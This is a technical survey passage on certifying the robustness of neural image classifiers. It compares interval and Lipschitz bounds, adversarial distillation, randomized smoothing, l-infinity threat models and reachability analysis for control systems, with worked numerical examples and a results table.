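Training with these intervals uses a loss computed from the worst score differences they allow. Interval bounds are looser than linear relaxations, but networks trained with them get better certificates. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) argues that this is because the looser bounds are smoother and more continuous, which makes them easier to optimize.

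Training on intervals alone greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, so recent methods mix it with training on attacks. The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, but this does not affect the certificates, because a verifier computes them after training, usually by combining linear bounds with branch-and-bound. Verification can be slow. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image, while a Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network.

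The most recent methods also use a teacher, a network trained only on attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which trains a student network on attacked images to match the teacher's probabilities for the originals. A second term in the loss penalizes the student's interval bounds.

Imitating the teacher also changes the margins that training aims for. With ordinary labels, the loss on an attacked image approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity, whereas with a teacher, the best margin between two classes is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities for them. If the teacher gives them 90% and 5%, the best margin is ln 18, or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

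### Certified and attack-measured accuracy

The table compares AD-CERT and CC-Dist (De Palma's method) with SortNet, which combines sorting with l-infinity distances and has a fixed Lipschitz constant of 1. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified and AutoAttack figures. A dash means no figure.

| Data and limit | Method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
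| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SortNet | 98.46% | – | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SortNet | 67.72% | – | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SortNet | 25.69% | – | 18.18% |
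| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is higher than AD-CERT's accuracy under attack, so SortNet is more robust there and not just easier to certify. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT is more robust. Its certified accuracy of 28.19% is higher than SortNet's accuracy on unaltered images, so even a better certificate could not raise SortNet's certified accuracy to that level.

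De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant have done better for years. Those networks also benefit from extra generated training images, which none of the results in the table use.

At 8/255, AD-CERT's true robust accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%, so a perfect verifier could add less than one percentage point. The larger losses come from training. The teacher for this setting, which has the same architecture as the student, classifies 41.99% of images correctly under attack and 73.55% of unaltered images, compared with the student's 53.69% on unaltered images. But Melis and colleagues could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images they tried, allowing 1,000 seconds for each.

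De Palma found nearly the same with other teachers. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, certified accuracy was 1.2% for a teacher trained at 2/255 and 0% for one trained at 8/255, although their accuracy under AutoAttack on the full test set was 73.26% and 41.62%. Most of the predictions that survived the attack are probably stable, but nobody can prove it. An enormous Lipschitz bound on a network like this gives very little information about how well the network resists attack.

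Two networks can also agree on ordinary images but behave very differently on the inputs between them, because matching outputs at the training images doesn't limit the slopes around them. Melis and colleagues trained a student to match a robust teacher's probabilities on unaltered CIFAR-10 images only. The student classified 81.32% of unaltered images correctly, slightly more than the teacher. Under attacks of 8/255, its accuracy was 0.52%, compared with the teacher's 42.48%.

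Jafarpour and colleagues compared Lipschitz and interval certificates for implicit networks on MNIST. When they penalized the l-infinity bound during training, they found a very large gap between the perturbations the bound could certify and those the networks withstood under attack. Training with interval-style bounds nearly closed the gap. With this training, certified accuracy was 83.13% and accuracy under projected gradient descent was 85.84% for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

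The Lipschitz method was faster. It checked all 10,000 test images in 2.3 seconds, compared with 11.3 seconds for the interval method, and a pass through the training data took 9.8 seconds instead of 23.9. But the interval method produced more accurate and more robust networks, and 11 seconds is a short time to check a whole test set.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and does not require access to its weights. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. The certificate is probabilistic because it relies on a sample of these classifications.

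For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the certified l2 radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This is closely related to a Lipschitz certificate, because adding noise averages out steep slopes, and Φ⁻¹ of the true vote share has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original classifier.

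Dividing the l2 radius by √d gives an l-infinity radius. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier assigns all of 100,000 noisy copies of an image to the same class. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.99993, and the l2 radius is 0.95. The l-infinity radius is then 4.4/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.63/255 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph.

Adding more noise increases the certified radius but obscures the image. Even with a unanimous vote, certifying an l-infinity radius of 8/255 requires a noise standard deviation σ of about 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet. The ImageNet value is more than three times the full range of a pixel, so almost nothing of the image would be left to classify.

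Other kinds of noise do not avoid the problem. Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, cite a 2020 paper by Blum and colleagues on the theoretical limits of smoothing for l-infinity certificates. Kumar and colleagues and Yang and colleagues published related limits the same year. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) evaluates a newer method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but still describes the l-infinity radii as inherently small for theoretical reasons.

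A weak smoothing certificate therefore provides little information about a classifier's robustness to perturbations spread across a large image. A large l2 radius from smoothing is still good evidence that the classifier is robust to changes with limited total energy.

### Whether an l-infinity limit fits the threat

According to Liang and Huang, a limit ε on the l-infinity norm of a perturbation is reasonable if no perturbation within it would change the label that a person gives the image. A wrong answer within such a limit is clearly the network's error, since the correct label has not changed. This condition is more careful than the usual argument for the l-infinity norm, which is that a small enough change to every pixel is invisible.

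The l-infinity norm is a good basis for finding faults but a weaker one for declaring a system safe, because many harmless-looking changes lie far outside any small limit. Shifting a pattern of black and white stripes by one pixel can change some pixels from 0 to 1, so the l-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible, although the picture looks the same.

Raising the limit to include changes like the shifted stripes, which are at a distance of 1 from the original image, doesn't work. With pixel values from 0 to 1, every image is within 0.5 of a uniform gray one. No classifier can certify a radius above 0.5 for two images of different classes, because the gray image would need both labels.

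Rotations and shifts require an input variable other than pixel values. For rotations, an assessor can fix the image and treat the classifier's score as a function of the angle. Bounding the slope of this one-input function over a few degrees is a much smaller problem than covering every change to 3,072 pixel values. The pixel-level constant could also give a bound, but usually a poor one. If rotating the image changes pixels by up to 0.1 per degree, a constant of 185 allows a score to change by up to 18.5 per degree.

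Interval methods suit patches better than a single l-infinity constant does, because the intervals can have a different width for each pixel. For a 5 × 5 pixel patch, the 75 color values under it can vary from 0 to 1 while all the others stay fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 28 × 28 = 784 positions for the patch, so a complete check requires 784 separate calculations.

Perceptual similarity is harder to express with the l-infinity norm, which ignores where a change is and what pattern it forms. A limit of 8/255 allows both a slight brightening of the whole image and a fine checkerboard of the same amplitude, although people may notice one and miss the other. It also rules out changing one pixel by 9/255, which almost nobody would see. An assessor who cares about what people notice can use l-infinity certificates as a minimum requirement, but needs other tests for unnoticeable changes that exceed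 the limit.

Brau and colleagues observe that the mathematics applies whether or not a perturbation is deliberate. But random noise rarely produces the worst-case perturbation, so an l-infinity certificate may be far stricter than necessary for a system that faces only random noise.

### Reachability and control

The l-infinity norm fits most naturally when each input has its own known error limit, as with calibrated sensors. The engineer then wants to know which outputs the network can produce, called the reachable set, and whether they are all safe. An l-infinity constant of L gives a simple bound on this set, since no output error can exceed L times the largest reading error.

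Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the exact range of each output is at least as informative as the Lipschitz bound. The same reasoning applies to class scores, where an exact direct bound is never worse than one from a local Lipschitz constant.

Computing exact ranges takes too much computation for large networks. For implicit networks, Jafarpour and colleagues instead run a network of twice the size that computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. This takes about as much computation as two runs of the original network. For ordinary layered networks, the method gives the same result as interval bound propagation.

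The two-neuron implicit network from the section on training shows the difference. It solves x₁ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ + u₁) and x₂ = max(0, 0.5x₂ + u₂), its output is x₁ + x₂, and its l-infinity constant is 4. If each coordinate of the input (1, −1) may be off by up to 0.1, the constant guarantees only that the output changes by at most 0.4. But x₂ stays at 0 for all these inputs, so x₁ = u₁/2 and the output changes by at most 0.05. The doubled network gives the exact output range, 0.45 to 0.55.

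A more naive interval method does much worse here, giving a range from 0 to 1.1, because it treats the −x₁ on the right-hand side as if it could differ from the x₁ on the left. It subtracts the upper limit of x₁ when computing the lower limit, and subtracts the lower limit when computing the upper. The method of Jafarpour and colleagues avoids this error by evaluating each neuron's effect on itself at the same limit it is computing.

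In a control system, the network's output influences its next input, so errors can build up over time. Suppose the network and the machine it controls together map the current state to the next one with an l-infinity Lipschitz constant L below 1, and disturbances change each entry by at most δ at every step. An error of e then becomes at most Le + δ after one step, so an error that starts at zero never exceeds δ/(1 − L). With L = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, every entry of the state stays within 0.1 of its intended value.

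This calculation needs a bound for the whole loop. Suppose a machine's next state is 1.2x + u, where x is its current state, and the controller sets u = −0.5x. The next state is then 0.7x, so errors shrink at every step. Bounding the machine and the controller separately gives 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, which would allow an error to grow about 200-fold in ten steps. The separate bounds drop the minus sign that makes the controller work. Interval bounds on the controller alone have the same problem. An engineer should instead combine the controller and a model of the machine into one function and bound that function.
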